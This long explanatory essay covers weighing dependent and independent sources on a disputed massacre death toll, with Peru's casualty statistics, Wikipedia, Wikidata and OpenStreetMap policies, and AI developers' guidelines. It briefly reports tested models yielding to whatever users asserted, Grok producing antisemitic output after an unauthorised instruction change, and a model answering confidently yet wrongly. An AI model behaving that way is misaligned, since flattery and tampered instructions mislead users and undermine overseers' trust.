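If two models learned an answer from the same Wikipedia article, their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct. The same holds for newspapers and witnesses relying on the same source, so when twenty outlets contradict three residents, the count matters less than how each of them learned what they report and whether they would have noticed an error.

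### Followers and independent witnesses

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears experts disagree and wonders whether to side with the larger group. Sometimes the group's size adds no evidence, as when a guru's many followers believe whatever the guru believes. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four merely passed it on.

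Goldman proves the point with *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Under this rule, a report is strong evidence for a claim if the report would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y then agrees. Their combined strength is the product of two ratios:

P(X asserts it | true) / P(X asserts it | false) × P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)

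The first ratio measures how strong the evidence is from X's report alone, and the second measures what Y's report adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y always agrees, so the second ratio is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it is a newspaper that prints 80% of an agency's stories and is no more likely to print the true ones than the false ones, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Most of the twenty outlets that printed the army's figure of 12 are probably like this. They may have left out other agency stories for lack of space, but that has nothing to do with whether the army told the truth.

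A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree when the first source is right than when it is wrong. This can be the case if the second source has a separate view of the event, as another eyewitness does, or if it looks for mistakes in the first source's reasons before agreeing. Suppose a news agency's figures are right five times out of six, and one newspaper phones the local hospital before printing them. The call exposes half of the agency's mistakes and never leads the newspaper to reject a correct figure. When that newspaper prints a figure, the probability that it is right rises from 83% to 91%. If nineteen more newspapers print the figure without phoning, the probability stays at 91%.

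A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

### Two replies

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argued in 2013 that people who depend on someone else's opinion can still add support for it. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains the argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If he first checks her working, or considers whether she is good at logic, his dependence is *autonomous*, and his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copies her without thinking, his answer adds nothing. Lackey puts this down to his irrational way of forming beliefs, so she sees no need for a general rule that dependent opinions don't count.

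Barnett accepts much of this but thinks the rule is still necessary. In his counterexample, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies. They are all rational, and none has copied another. Yet a million of their verdicts provide no more evidence than one, because anyone who knew the method could predict the rest from the first. Barnett's proposed test of complete dependence is whether a listener who knows the first opinion could predict the second with certainty before hearing it.

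This test catches dependence that a search for copied text would miss. If twenty reporters each phoned the army's press office and wrote their own story, no sentences would match, but anyone could have predicted that all twenty would report 12.

Residents can also agree for reasons other than what they saw. Suppose a village supports a rebel group, and its people would accuse the army of a massacre whatever had happened. If three residents made that accusation, their agreement would be little evidence that a massacre took place, even if they had never spoken to each other.

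*What to Believe Now*, Alexandra's (2014) review of David Coady's book of the same name, describes Coady's reply to Goldman about choosing whom to follow. Coady calls the ability to tell who is knowledgeable *meta-expertise*. He argues that most climate scientists have not personally checked every finding behind their view of global warming, but they are good judges of which colleagues to trust. Their agreement is therefore evidence, even if many of them rely on the work of a few. Alexandra finds this argument persuasive.

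Newspaper editors also have meta-expertise. They know which agencies make things up, so twenty subscriptions to one agency are a good sign that it is honest. But this is evidence about the agency, and a reader should count it once, when deciding how far to trust the agency in general. The editors chose the agency long before the attack, so their choice contains no information about the village. Barnett makes a similar point about the exam. If Chad has judged Beth to be good at logic and then misses the exam because he is ill, his opinion of her is worth as much as if he had been there and copied her answer.

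### How many reports is twenty?

Most sources are neither complete copies nor completely independent, and statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. It comes from averaging measurements. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*n*, so it becomes more precise as *n* grows. If the errors of every pair of measurements have a correlation of *r*, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The measurements are then only as useful as a smaller number of independent ones:

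effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twenty outlets with a correlation of 0.9, this is 20/18.1, or about 1.1. A thousand such outlets would also count as about 1.1, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. Three residents whose errors are unrelated count as three, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, which is still more than the twenty outlets.

The effective number of sources falls only when the sources tend to be wrong about the same stories. Two honest reporters who each get five stories in six right will agree about 72% of the time without any contact, because both are usually right, and that sort of agreement is a reason to believe them.

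The 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a case like the village. Someone could estimate it by taking old stories that turned out to be false and counting how many outlets printed the same mistake. The formula also treats all sources as equally good, but one report by a forensic team that dug up the graves would be stronger evidence than three from people who heard shooting at night.

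### The village in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that before hearing from any resident, a model considers the published figure four times as likely to be right as wrong. That is odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Suppose also that each resident's report of about 40 deaths is three times as likely if the published figure is wrong as if it is right. Each independent report then divides the odds by three:

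| Independent reports | Odds for the published figure | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 4 to 27 | 13% |

If all three residents are repeating one neighbour's account, they count as one report, and the published figure is still 57% likely to be right. For cases in between, the effective number of independent reports gives a rough answer. With a correlation of 0.5, the three reports count as 1.5, and the probability falls to about 43%. If the residents each saw the bodies themselves, the same three statements make the published figure very probably wrong.

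The starting odds should already include everything the army and the press have reported, so it would be a mistake to multiply them again for each outlet. Suppose each of the twenty stories were treated as separate evidence, three times as likely to appear if the figure was right as if it was wrong. Their combined strength would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, even though they all came from a single army statement, and a village could not produce enough witnesses to outweigh that.

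The other two numbers are guesses, and the result is sensitive to both. Someone who trusts this army enough to start at 20 to 1 would still give the published figure a 43% chance of being right after three independent reports. With the original odds, the chance would be 54% if each resident's report were only one and a half times as likely when the figure is wrong as when it is right. Three independent witnesses should still cause real doubt unless the reader is nearly certain of the army's figure or thinks the residents' word is close to worthless.

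The calculation also doesn't show that 40 people died. It shows that 12 is probably wrong, and the true figure could be 25.

### In favour of the published account

The main argument for deferring to published sources is that a model can't tell who is speaking. Anyone can type that they live in the village, so a user's testimony is much weaker evidence than the same testimony from a known resident. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weaker.

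Suppose a real resident would report 40 deaths with a probability of 0.6 if the published figure is wrong and 0.2 if it is right, which gives the ratio of three used above. Now suppose that half the people who claim to be residents are propagandists who would report 40 in any case:

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3

If each claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 3, three independent claims lower the probability that the published figure is right from 80% to 65%, not to 13%. If one propagandist made all three claims from different accounts, they should count as a single claim, which lowers the probability only to 75%.

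Real residents can be wrong too. They may count people who fled as dead, or several may report the same missing cousin under different names. An armed group that controls the village may decide what people tell outsiders. Some residents may also want revenge or compensation. Goldman argues that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a listener should trust the other. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had funded.

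That advice doesn't favour the army, which has at least as much reason to understate the deaths as the residents have to exaggerate them. When both sides have an interest, their past records may be more useful. Goldman points out that a layperson who can't judge an expert's prediction of an eclipse can easily check it on the day. Similarly, a reader can look for earlier attacks where an investigation later established the death toll, and see whether the army's first figure or the residents' was closer.

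The case for deferring to a published account is strongest when somebody has checked it and the local claim comes from an unknown person in a chat window. It is much weaker when the published account is one side's press release and the local claim comes from people a journalist or researcher has met.

### In favour of the witnesses

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts of rape despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. The injustice harms Robinson and also leaves the jury with a false belief.

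Fricker asks listeners to notice and correct for prejudice that has lowered their opinion of a speaker, not to believe everyone. So it isn't a testimonial injustice for a model to give little weight to an anonymous claim, provided it would treat an anonymous claim from a general the same way. It could be one if the model gives less weight to a named villager than to a named official when both have described what they saw. Most models tested so far rank private people below institutions even when nothing is known about either. That ranking may be accurate in some subjects, since many government agencies keep good records, but it is a poor guide when the agency is accused of the killing.

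The other argument is that witnesses know things nobody has published. Residents know who was at home that night, who has not been seen since and where the graves are. Unless they tell someone, an editor or a model can't learn this from published sources, however carefully it reads them.

Even a report that has passed through several people may deserve some trust. Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, calls the usual arguments against believing rumours "extremely weak". He later argued that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people don't want to look gullible, so they tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra replies that people often find a false story plausible because it fits their other false beliefs. In medieval Europe, for example, the lie that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely among people who already hated Jews.

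Alexandra accepts that rumours are often accurate in one setting, the workplace. Research going back to the 1940s found that rumours there tend to be true and to get more accurate with time. He gives three reasons: the people talking care about the subject, several of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable.

In a village after an attack, everyone cares who died, many people know something about it, and they know who exaggerates, so a false story that a neighbour is dead won't last long. Once the rumour reaches the capital or a foreign website, few of the people repeating it could correct it, and many may like it because it makes an enemy look bad. The text a model draws on is more likely to come from these outside sources than from the village.

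### Wikipedia's experiment with interviews

In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, tried to get unpublished knowledge into Wikipedia. The Centre for Internet & Society's *People are Knowledge* explains why. In 2005 Britain published one book for every 372 people, South Africa one for every 7,869 and India one for roughly every 11,000. Few of the South African and Indian books were scholarly works in local languages. An editor writing about a local custom in Northern Sotho, a South African language with about 5 million speakers, might have nothing to cite. Thousands of articles in such languages had no citations.

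Prabhala proposed *oral citations*. Volunteers would interview several people who knew a subject, publish the recordings, and cite them as they would cite a book. He worked with Wikipedia editors in Northern Sotho, Hindi and Malayalam. The organisers expected trouble with Wikipedia's rule against original research.

In *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed*, Ford follows one of the resulting articles, about surr, a children's game from the villages of northern India. Two teams of four play on a field divided into quarters, and one team tries to get through all four without being touched. The article cited recorded interviews with two Indian public servants who described the game.

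When editors discussed the recordings on English Wikipedia's noticeboard for sources in February 2012, one objected that the man interviewed had no academic authority and was "simply a layperson". Another pointed out that Prabhala was not a professional ethnographer. On a mailing list, Ziko van Dijk, a historian and long-standing Wikipedia editor, called witnesses "the most unreliable source ever". He argued that even honest witnesses remember poorly and that one person's experience may not be typical, so a scholar has to record many accounts and compare them. Ting Chen, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, answered that there are too few scholars to do this for everything people find important.

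The discussion ended within a week without agreement. Opponents put warning tags on the surr article, deleted some of its text and removed the links to the recordings. Ford reports that ten years later the article was still there but very short, and its only linked source was a newspaper article about the game. Prabhala told her he was bitterly disappointed.

Some editors remained interested. In a discussion attached to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), one said that an article could use interviews with a community's cultural leaders if it presented them as the leaders' own account. Another asked how the system would deal with fringe ideas that had no other support.

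That question is harder to answer for a massacre than for a game. Nobody gains by lying about the rules of surr, and many people in the region could correct a mistake. Someone could gain by falsely accusing the army of a massacre, and fewer people could correct the account. Publishing a recording of a resident who accuses the army could also put the resident in danger. However, readers could verify from the recording that a resident said 40, just as they can verify from the agency's story only that the army said 12.

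Van Dijk was right that someone has to collect many accounts and compare them. A better answer to his objection than the one he got is that researchers who count the dead after wars do this with tens of thousands of accounts at a time.

### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

After a war, several organisations may have made lists of the dead. A church may have interviewed families, a human rights group collected cases for court, and a government office registered people for compensation. Each list is incomplete, but if the lists include names, the overlap between them helps researchers estimate how many of the dead are missing from all of them. This method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals.

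Suppose one list has 400 names and another has 300, and 60 names are on both. The second list includes 60 of the 400 people on the first, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of everyone who died, its 300 names are 15% of the total, so the total is

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

Together the lists name 640 people, so by this estimate another 1,360 people died who are on neither list. If 200 names had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 600, and the lists would have been nearly complete.

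Matching the names takes skill because families spell them differently and many people have the same name. If 20 of the 60 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

The calculation also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If the church sent families on to the human rights group, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if families who trusted one organisation avoided the other, because the lists then overlap too little.

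Lists can be dependent even if the organisations had no contact. In an invented example, 1,000 people died in a town and 1,000 in the mountains. Each organisation records 40% of the deaths in the area where it is based and 10% of the deaths in the other area. The correct total is 2,000:

| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both organisations based in the town | 500 | 500 | 170 | 1,471 |
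| One in the town, one in the mountains | 500 | 500 | 80 | 3,125 |

Researchers can correct this by estimating each area separately, which gives 1,000 for the town and 1,000 for the mountains in both rows. This works only if they know which differences matter and have enough names in each group. With three or more lists, they can also use how the lists overlap to estimate how much they depend on one another.

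For one village, the numbers are small, so any estimate would be rough. Suppose two residents each list the dead they know of. One lists 24 people and the other 20, with 12 names on both lists. The estimate is 40, but it would change a good deal if the lists shared a few more or fewer names. The 32 different names are more useful. If a journalist confirms that even half of those people died in the attack, the army's figure of 12 is too low, regardless of the estimate.

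### Counting the dead in Peru

Between 1980 and 2000, Peru's government fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, mostly in poor rural areas. A Truth and Reconciliation Commission collected testimony, and its records and five other organisations' lists together named 21,951 different victims. In 2003 the commission published an estimate, based on the overlaps between the six lists, that 69,280 people had been killed, more of them by the Shining Path than by the state.

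The lists differed widely on who was responsible. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) reports that COMISEDH, a human rights group, attributed 92.5% of the deaths it recorded to the state and 2.5% to the Shining Path. The commission attributed 34% of the deaths in its own records to the state and 51% to the Shining Path. A model using only the human rights groups' reports would have had several sources in agreement but, if the commission was right, would have identified the wrong main perpetrator.

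This difference also made the estimate difficult. The commission's list included 9,034 of the 9,336 named victims of the Shining Path, so there was hardly any overlap between lists from which to estimate how many were missing. The statisticians instead estimated the killings by both sides together and subtracted a separate estimate of those by the state, which gave an estimate of 31,331 killings by the Shining Path.

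In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón argued that this subtraction exaggerated the Shining Path's killings. He estimated them directly from the places where the lists did overlap, and got 18,341. The commission had attributed 20,458 killings to the state, so if both numbers were right, the state was the main killer, not the Shining Path as the commission had concluded.

The commission's statisticians replied that his figure was impossible. After the commission finished, a government ministry had published another list, with 20,468 victims. It attributed 12,442 deaths to the Shining Path, and 8,352 of those people were on none of the earlier lists. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru*, a post by the group that includes some of those statisticians, compares the numbers:

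| Killings by the Shining Path | |
|---|---|
| Named victims, where a record gives the perpetrator | 17,687 |
| Named victims, with a share of those whose killer is unknown | 19,636 |
| Rendón's estimate of all victims | 18,341 |
| The commission's estimate of all victims | 31,331 |
| Simple two-list estimate, using the ministry's list | 32,691 |

An estimate of all the victims, named and unnamed, can't be lower than the number already named. The two-list estimate uses the same calculation as before. The earlier lists had 10,634 victims of the Shining Path, the ministry's list had 13,342, and 4,340 were on both. The result gives an idea of the scale, but HRDAG doesn't recommend it as a serious estimate because the lists were not independent. HRDAG also objects that the places where lists overlap are not typical of the rest of the country.

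Rendón replied that the 17,687 named victims were closer to his estimate than to the commission's, and that the commission's method sometimes predicted a negative number of killings. The first point is weak because nobody would expect the lists to name every victim. The second is a fair criticism of estimating by subtraction.

"Impossible" is a little too strong, however. The margin of error for Rendón's estimate ran from 15,637 to 21,045, and the 19,636 named victims fall within it. But even at the top of that range, the lists would include 93% of the people the Shining Path killed, in a war in which each new list had added thousands of previously unknown victims. The true number of named victims would also be lower if the statisticians had missed many people who were on both lists under different spellings. They calculate that Rendón's estimate of 15,089, which excludes victims whose killer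 is unknown, would require 63% more matches than they found.

Manrique-Vallier and two colleagues, who had all worked on the commission's estimate, then repeated the analysis with seven lists. The ministry's list gave them enough overlap to estimate the Shining Path's killings without subtraction. They used a model that sorts victims into hidden groups with different chances of appearing on each list, and divided the country into 26 regions. To avoid choosing regions that gave a result they liked, one of them drew the boundaries without seeing the numbers while the other two ran the calculations.

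The recommended estimate is 58,234 deaths, with a 95% range of 56,741 to 61,289. Under weaker assumptions about how likely each victim was to appear on the lists, the estimate is 65,958, with a range of 61,462 to 75,387. The Shining Path accounts for about 34,000 of the estimated deaths under both sets of assumptions, while the state accounts for 22,331 under the first and 29,391 under the second. The probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is close to 100% under the first set and about 90% under the second.

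The two ranges don't overlap, so neither covers the full uncertainty. An early version of the analysis, which did not divide the country into regions, gave a total of about 80,000. All these estimates start from the same 34,962 named people, most of whom are on record because somebody who knew them told an interviewer what happened.

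## How a model can state a disputed or poorly documented answer

The statisticians who counted Peru's dead could publish two estimates and a paper explaining why they differed, but a person who asks an assistant about the village will probably read only a few sentences. The best way for the assistant to show briefly how good the evidence is depends on what people disagree about.

### Six ways to answer

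Suppose a regional newspaper has now published the residents' figure, so an assistant that searches the web can find both 12 and 40. It could answer in any of these forms:

| Form | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | Twelve people died. |
| Attributed statement | The army says that 12 people died. |
| Range with its origins | Reports range from 12 deaths (the army) to about 40 (residents). |
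| Views side by side | The army says its soldiers fought insurgents. Residents say they shot unarmed people. |
| Abstention | I don't know how many people died. |
| Question to the user | Do you mean the attack in March or the one in May? |

A flat statement is the easiest to read and the best form for most questions. Readers don't need a source for the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But when a number is stated flatly, they can't tell whether it comes from a careful count or a press release.

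If a model accurately attributes a figure to an army, its statement is true even if the army lied. A model can therefore attribute everything it writes and still not help the user decide whom to believe. It also has to name the source that supplied the figure. If Wikipedia and twenty news outlets repeat an army's figure, the model should write "according to the army" so that the reader knows it came from a party to the violence.

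A range shows how far apart the accounts are, but readers may mistake it for a statistical margin of error. Unlike the ranges for Peru, the range from 12 to 40 only combines two claims, so the true number could be 9 or 55. Readers might also settle on the midpoint, 26, which nobody has reported. Saying where each number came from makes both mistakes less likely.

Presenting views side by side works well for questions of judgment or blame, where each party has an argument as well as a figure. The risk is false balance, which Wikipedia's editors objected to in Jimmy Wales's proposed opening for the "Gaza genocide" article.

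Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested rarely abstained, even when two equally plausible sources conflicted. Abstaining is right when a model has no evidence, but if an assistant has found two conflicting figures, answering "I don't know" would withhold them from the user.

If a village was attacked twice or shares its name with another, it can help for the model to ask which one the user means. Answering takes the user time, so the question should be about something the user knows. If the model asks "Which source do you trust?", the user still has to work out which account is right.

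### Facts, law and names

The question of how many people died in the village has one right answer, even if nobody ever finds it. More evidence, such as a list of names, would bring people closer to it. A model should give each figure with its source and, if the evidence allows, indicate which is more likely to be wrong. If a forensic team later identifies 38 bodies, the model should give that figure and stop presenting the army's as a reasonable alternative.

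Who owns a territory is largely a question of law. No measurement can settle it, and a model cannot average the answers "India" and "Pakistan". It can still report facts that anyone can check, such as who governs the place, who claims it, which governments accept each claim and whether a court has ruled. A one-word answer about Crimea would omit nearly all of this.

Choosing one name for a disputed place can look like taking a side. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories*, South Korea controls and Japan claims the Liancourt Rocks, which are called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese. A model can use the name in the user's question and mention the others once, which adds only a few words.

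Some disputes are about both facts and definitions. Whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza depends on what happened there and on how to apply a legal definition. A model can state the well-documented events as fact and say who has reached or rejected the legal conclusion. If it attributed everything, a reader might think the events were in doubt.

### Two values in one database

Wikidata, which stores facts as short statements, can hold two death tolls for the same attack. Each can have its own source and *qualifiers*, which are details such as a date or counting method. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, a value's rank is "normal" by default, and editors can change it to "preferred" or "deprecated". If they reach a consensus, Wikidata asks them to mark the agreed value as preferred, but they can keep other views as additional values with sources.

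Editors of the village's entry might therefore give 12 preferred rank and keep 40 at normal rank. A person who opened the entry would see both. But the simplest kind of Wikidata query returns only the highest-ranked values, so a developer who built a dataset with it would get 12 and no sign of a disagreement. If the editors left both values at normal rank, the developer would get both.

Editors can also attach a "statement disputed by" qualifier, which names whoever rejects a value. An assistant could use it to identify that the residents dispute the army's figure without having to interpret an article. But Wikidata Quality Days' *Controversies in Wikidata*, a short study of the qualifier, found that editors make only limited use of it, so a statement without it may still be in dispute.

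### A map of who is in control

OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers build and anyone can reuse. The volunteers can't label a border "according to the army", so they need a rule for where to draw it.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013) explains to governments that volunteers record what is "on the ground" and treat names, borders and descriptions separately. A street's main name is the one on its sign, and extra fields hold its names in other languages. A border generally follows physical control. A working civilian airport in a disputed territory appears on the map as a civilian airport, whatever its legal status. The foundation adds that an entry doesn't imply legal correctness in any jurisdiction.

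A visitor can often check the rule by seeing whose police are at the checkpoint. The rule also gives the foundation a consistent reply to complaints. In May 2026, the board discussed complaints about the borders of Cyprus, Georgia and Kuwait, according to draft minutes by Kazazi (2026), in *Board/Minutes/2026-05*. Cyprus's ambassador in London had written about being on the island when Turkey invaded. The board called the letter heartfelt but kept its policy of drawing borders according to which police and army are in charge. It is now rewriting the 2013 document.

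But that document asks for the border that is "most widely internationally recognised" and also best fits the situation on the ground. When recognition and control point to different borders, volunteers have not always made the same choice, as these cases from the OpenStreetMap Wiki show:

| Place | Situation on the ground | On the map |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Governs itself | Separate from China, although most countries don't formally recognise it |
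| Kashmir | India and Pakistan hold different parts | Divided along the Line of Control |
| Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Russia captured them in 2008 | Inside Georgia (as of 2023) |
| Crimea | Russia annexed it in 2014 | Inside both Russia and Ukraine |
| Machias Seal Island | Only Canadians stay there | Inside the United States |

The rule can be hard to apply, as in Crimea. The volunteers who handle disputes put Crimea in both Russia and Ukraine in June 2014, when the situation still seemed unstable. In November 2018 they voted to assign it to the country in control, as they do elsewhere, but the board rescinded that decision on December 10, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018-11-14 Crimea* (2018). The exception is still in place.

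During that argument, one volunteer wanted a way to record one country's view of another country's extent. Hormann (2018), in *DWG policy on Crimea*, objected that nobody could verify such entries, because political factions within a country often disagree about its extent. Hormann argued that OpenStreetMap should instead hold "a single consistent model" of what people can observe. But anyone can check what a government officially claims, just as anyone can check that the army said 12, although a label like "Morocco's view" can hide disagreement among Moroccans.

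A language model can say who controls a place in one sentence and who claims it in the next, which a map has less room to do. If a model adopts OpenStreetMap's rule, it should also choose its verb carefully. Both sides accept that "Russia controls Crimea", but "Crimea is in Russia" will sound to many readers like a legal judgment.

Commercial map makers often avoid choosing by showing different borders to different people. Google Maps has shown users in India a solid border around all of Kashmir, while users elsewhere saw dashed lines. Anyone can do the same with OpenStreetMap's data, and one site, openstreetmap.in, draws the borders India claims. This keeps a map legal in each country, but the people closest to a dispute may never learn from the map that it exists. An assistant that names a different owner of the Spratly Islands in each language has the same effect, though not because of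 any policy.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The rules below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, when it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

Models should fairly describe the significant perspectives on a topic, particularly those backed by reliable sources. They should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule resembles Wikipedia's due weight, but it combines two measures that can conflict. In the village case, the army's figure is widely accepted but has weak evidence. The rule doesn't specify which measure should count for more, or what to do when an official body is a party to the dispute.

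OpenAI also warns against false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view, and against avoiding a subject because it is sensitive. In its example about Tiananmen Square, a good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and China's censorship of the subject. Refusing to discuss them counts as a violation, and so does describing the square as a tourist would.

On uncertainty, the company ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

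1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

By this ranking, a model should not guess 12 and add "I think" if it has little reason to believe the number. But the ranking gives little guidance on "the army says 12", which is true whatever the death toll was. A model could avoid the bottom two places by attributing every claim, but its answers would be accurate without being very useful.

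By default, models should express doubt in ordinary words, such as "I believe", and give percentages only when asked. They should round uncertain numbers or give a range. In one example, the company accepts "100-150" as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, and rejects 127. Avoiding percentages makes sense for the village, because any percentage would depend on guesses about how honest the army and the residents are. But one reader could take "probably" to mean 55% and another could take it to mean 95%.

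Another of the Spec's examples, about Paraguay's population, seems to overlook a disagreement between official sources. The approved answer is "approximately 6,972,807" in January 2025, from a website that uses United Nations data. OpenAI marks 6,109,644, from Paraguay's 2022 census, as a violation because it is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and populations don't normally grow that much in two or three years. More likely, the census and the UN data disagree. A better answer would be "about 6 to 7 million", followed by both sources. This would also follow OpenAI's advice on round numbers.

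OpenAI's example about a company takeover would also need changes before a model applied it to a conflict. The example says that a model asked why Acme wants to buy XYZ should mention what reports suggest and add that neither company has officially confirmed it. Although that is sensible for a takeover, telling a reader that "the army has not confirmed the residents' figure" for the village would be true but misleading, because the residents accuse the army of the killing.

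### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes the standing instructions that its chat apps give Claude at the start of each conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, tells Claude to be cautious about sharing its own opinions on contested political topics and to give a fair, accurate overview of existing positions instead. If a user demands a yes or no on a contested question, Claude can decline to give one and explain why. If asked whether Kashmir belongs to India, Claude could therefore say who governs each part and who claims it.

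Two of the instructions apply more directly to the village. If Claude can't verify a specific figure, it should say so when it states the figure, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know. OpenAI lets its models put a warning beside the uncertain part or at the end of the answer. Anthropic's placement is better for a disputed death toll, because people often copy a number without the paragraph that follows it.

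Claude Fable 5.1 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of June 2026. When a user mentions something later that it can't verify without a search, it is instructed to neither confirm nor deny it. If Claude follows this instruction, a resident who describes an attack from last month would get neither automatic agreement nor a correction from an old article. That would be an improvement on the models that Li and colleagues tested, which often gave way to whatever the user asserted.

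OpenAI and Anthropic both want a model to describe the main positions fairly and to admit ignorance rather than invent a figure. OpenAI gives more guidance on sources and proportion. Anthropic's section on even-handedness covers how to present positions people hold, but not how to weigh an army's statement against a witness's.

### Whether models follow the rules

A written rule is only evidence of what a developer wants. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet follow the Spec perfectly. Researchers have begun to measure this gap with methods such as *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' specifications.

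Developers also publish their own results. Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025) reported one such score. But even-handedness is different from accuracy, since a model could treat an army's supporters and critics with equal courtesy and still give both the wrong death toll.

Company documents can leave out important ways a model could break the rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its standing instructions. The risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. Someone with the same access could change how a model describes a disputed territory, and far fewer users would notice.

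There seems to be no published test of whether models follow these rules when they answer questions about contested places.

### How sure is "probably"?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A word like "probably" is useful only if the model is right more often when it leaves the word out.

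GPT-4.1's answers about American counties give reason for doubt, since it never declined a statistical question and got nearly all of them wrong.

A model can also be calibrated on average and badly overconfident about places with thin coverage. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence each time:

| Questions about | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered places | 900 | 855 | 95% |
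| Places with thin coverage | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All places | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A user who asks about a remote district gets a wrong answer more than half the time, worded as confidently as an answer about Paris, even though the bottom row looks perfect. To find this problem, a developer has to measure calibration separately for places with few published sources.

### Two answers about the village

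In this example, an assistant has found the agency's report, its twenty reprints, the Wikipedia article and the regional newspaper's interviews with three residents. A poor answer might be:

> Twelve people died in the attack, according to Wikipedia and more than twenty news sources. Unverified local claims put the number higher. Casualty figures in conflict zones are often disputed, so none of these numbers is certain.

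A better one would be:

> I found two very different figures and no independent count. The army said 12 people died. The Wikipedia article and the international reports take that number from one news agency, which got it from the army. Three residents told a regional newspaper that about 40 people died, and each described seeing bodies. If they saw them separately, 12 is probably too low, although the true number may not be 40. The latest report I found is from May, so there may be newer evidence.

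The poor answer presents more than twenty publications as if each had checked the number, while the better one traces the figure to the army, its only source. An assistant has to open the articles to trace it, since a list of search results won't show where each outlet got its figure.

The poor answer calls only the residents' account "unverified", although nobody has verified the army's figure either. The better answer describes what each party said and how the residents say they know. It also says that the published figure is probably too low if the residents saw the bodies separately, because an assistant that has a reason to favour one account should give that reason.

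The warning at the end of the poor answer could apply to any war, so it gives the reader no information about this attack. The better answer names two specific gaps, the lack of an independent count and the date of the latest report, and a reader could look for newer evidence on both.

The better answer is more than twice as long, and many users want one line. A model can keep the most important parts in one sentence, such as "The army says 12 and residents say about 40, with no independent count that I could find."

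If the newspaper had published nothing and the user was the one reporting 40 deaths, the assistant would have less evidence. It could reply that the only published figure is the army's, that it can't confirm the user's account, and that the lack of other reports is only weak evidence against that account because few reporters cover the area. It could then ask whether the user saw the bodies or has a list of names. The question is worth asking here because the answer would change how much weight the account deserves.

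### An answer about Western Sahara

Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony on the Atlantic coast of Africa. "Which country is it in?" has no good one-word answer, because the places where people look for one, including maps, encyclopedias and government websites, may be describing control, a claim or a legal status. An assistant with information up to the end of 2025 could separate them like this:

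| | As of the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Morocco controls most of the territory, including the coast and the main towns. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence, holds a thinly populated strip inland. |
| Who claims it? | Morocco claims all of it. So does the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which Polisario declared in 1976. |
| Who recognises the claims? | The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty in 2020 and Israel in 2023. Dozens of countries have recognised the Sahrawi republic, though many have withdrawn or suspended this. It is a member of the African Union. |
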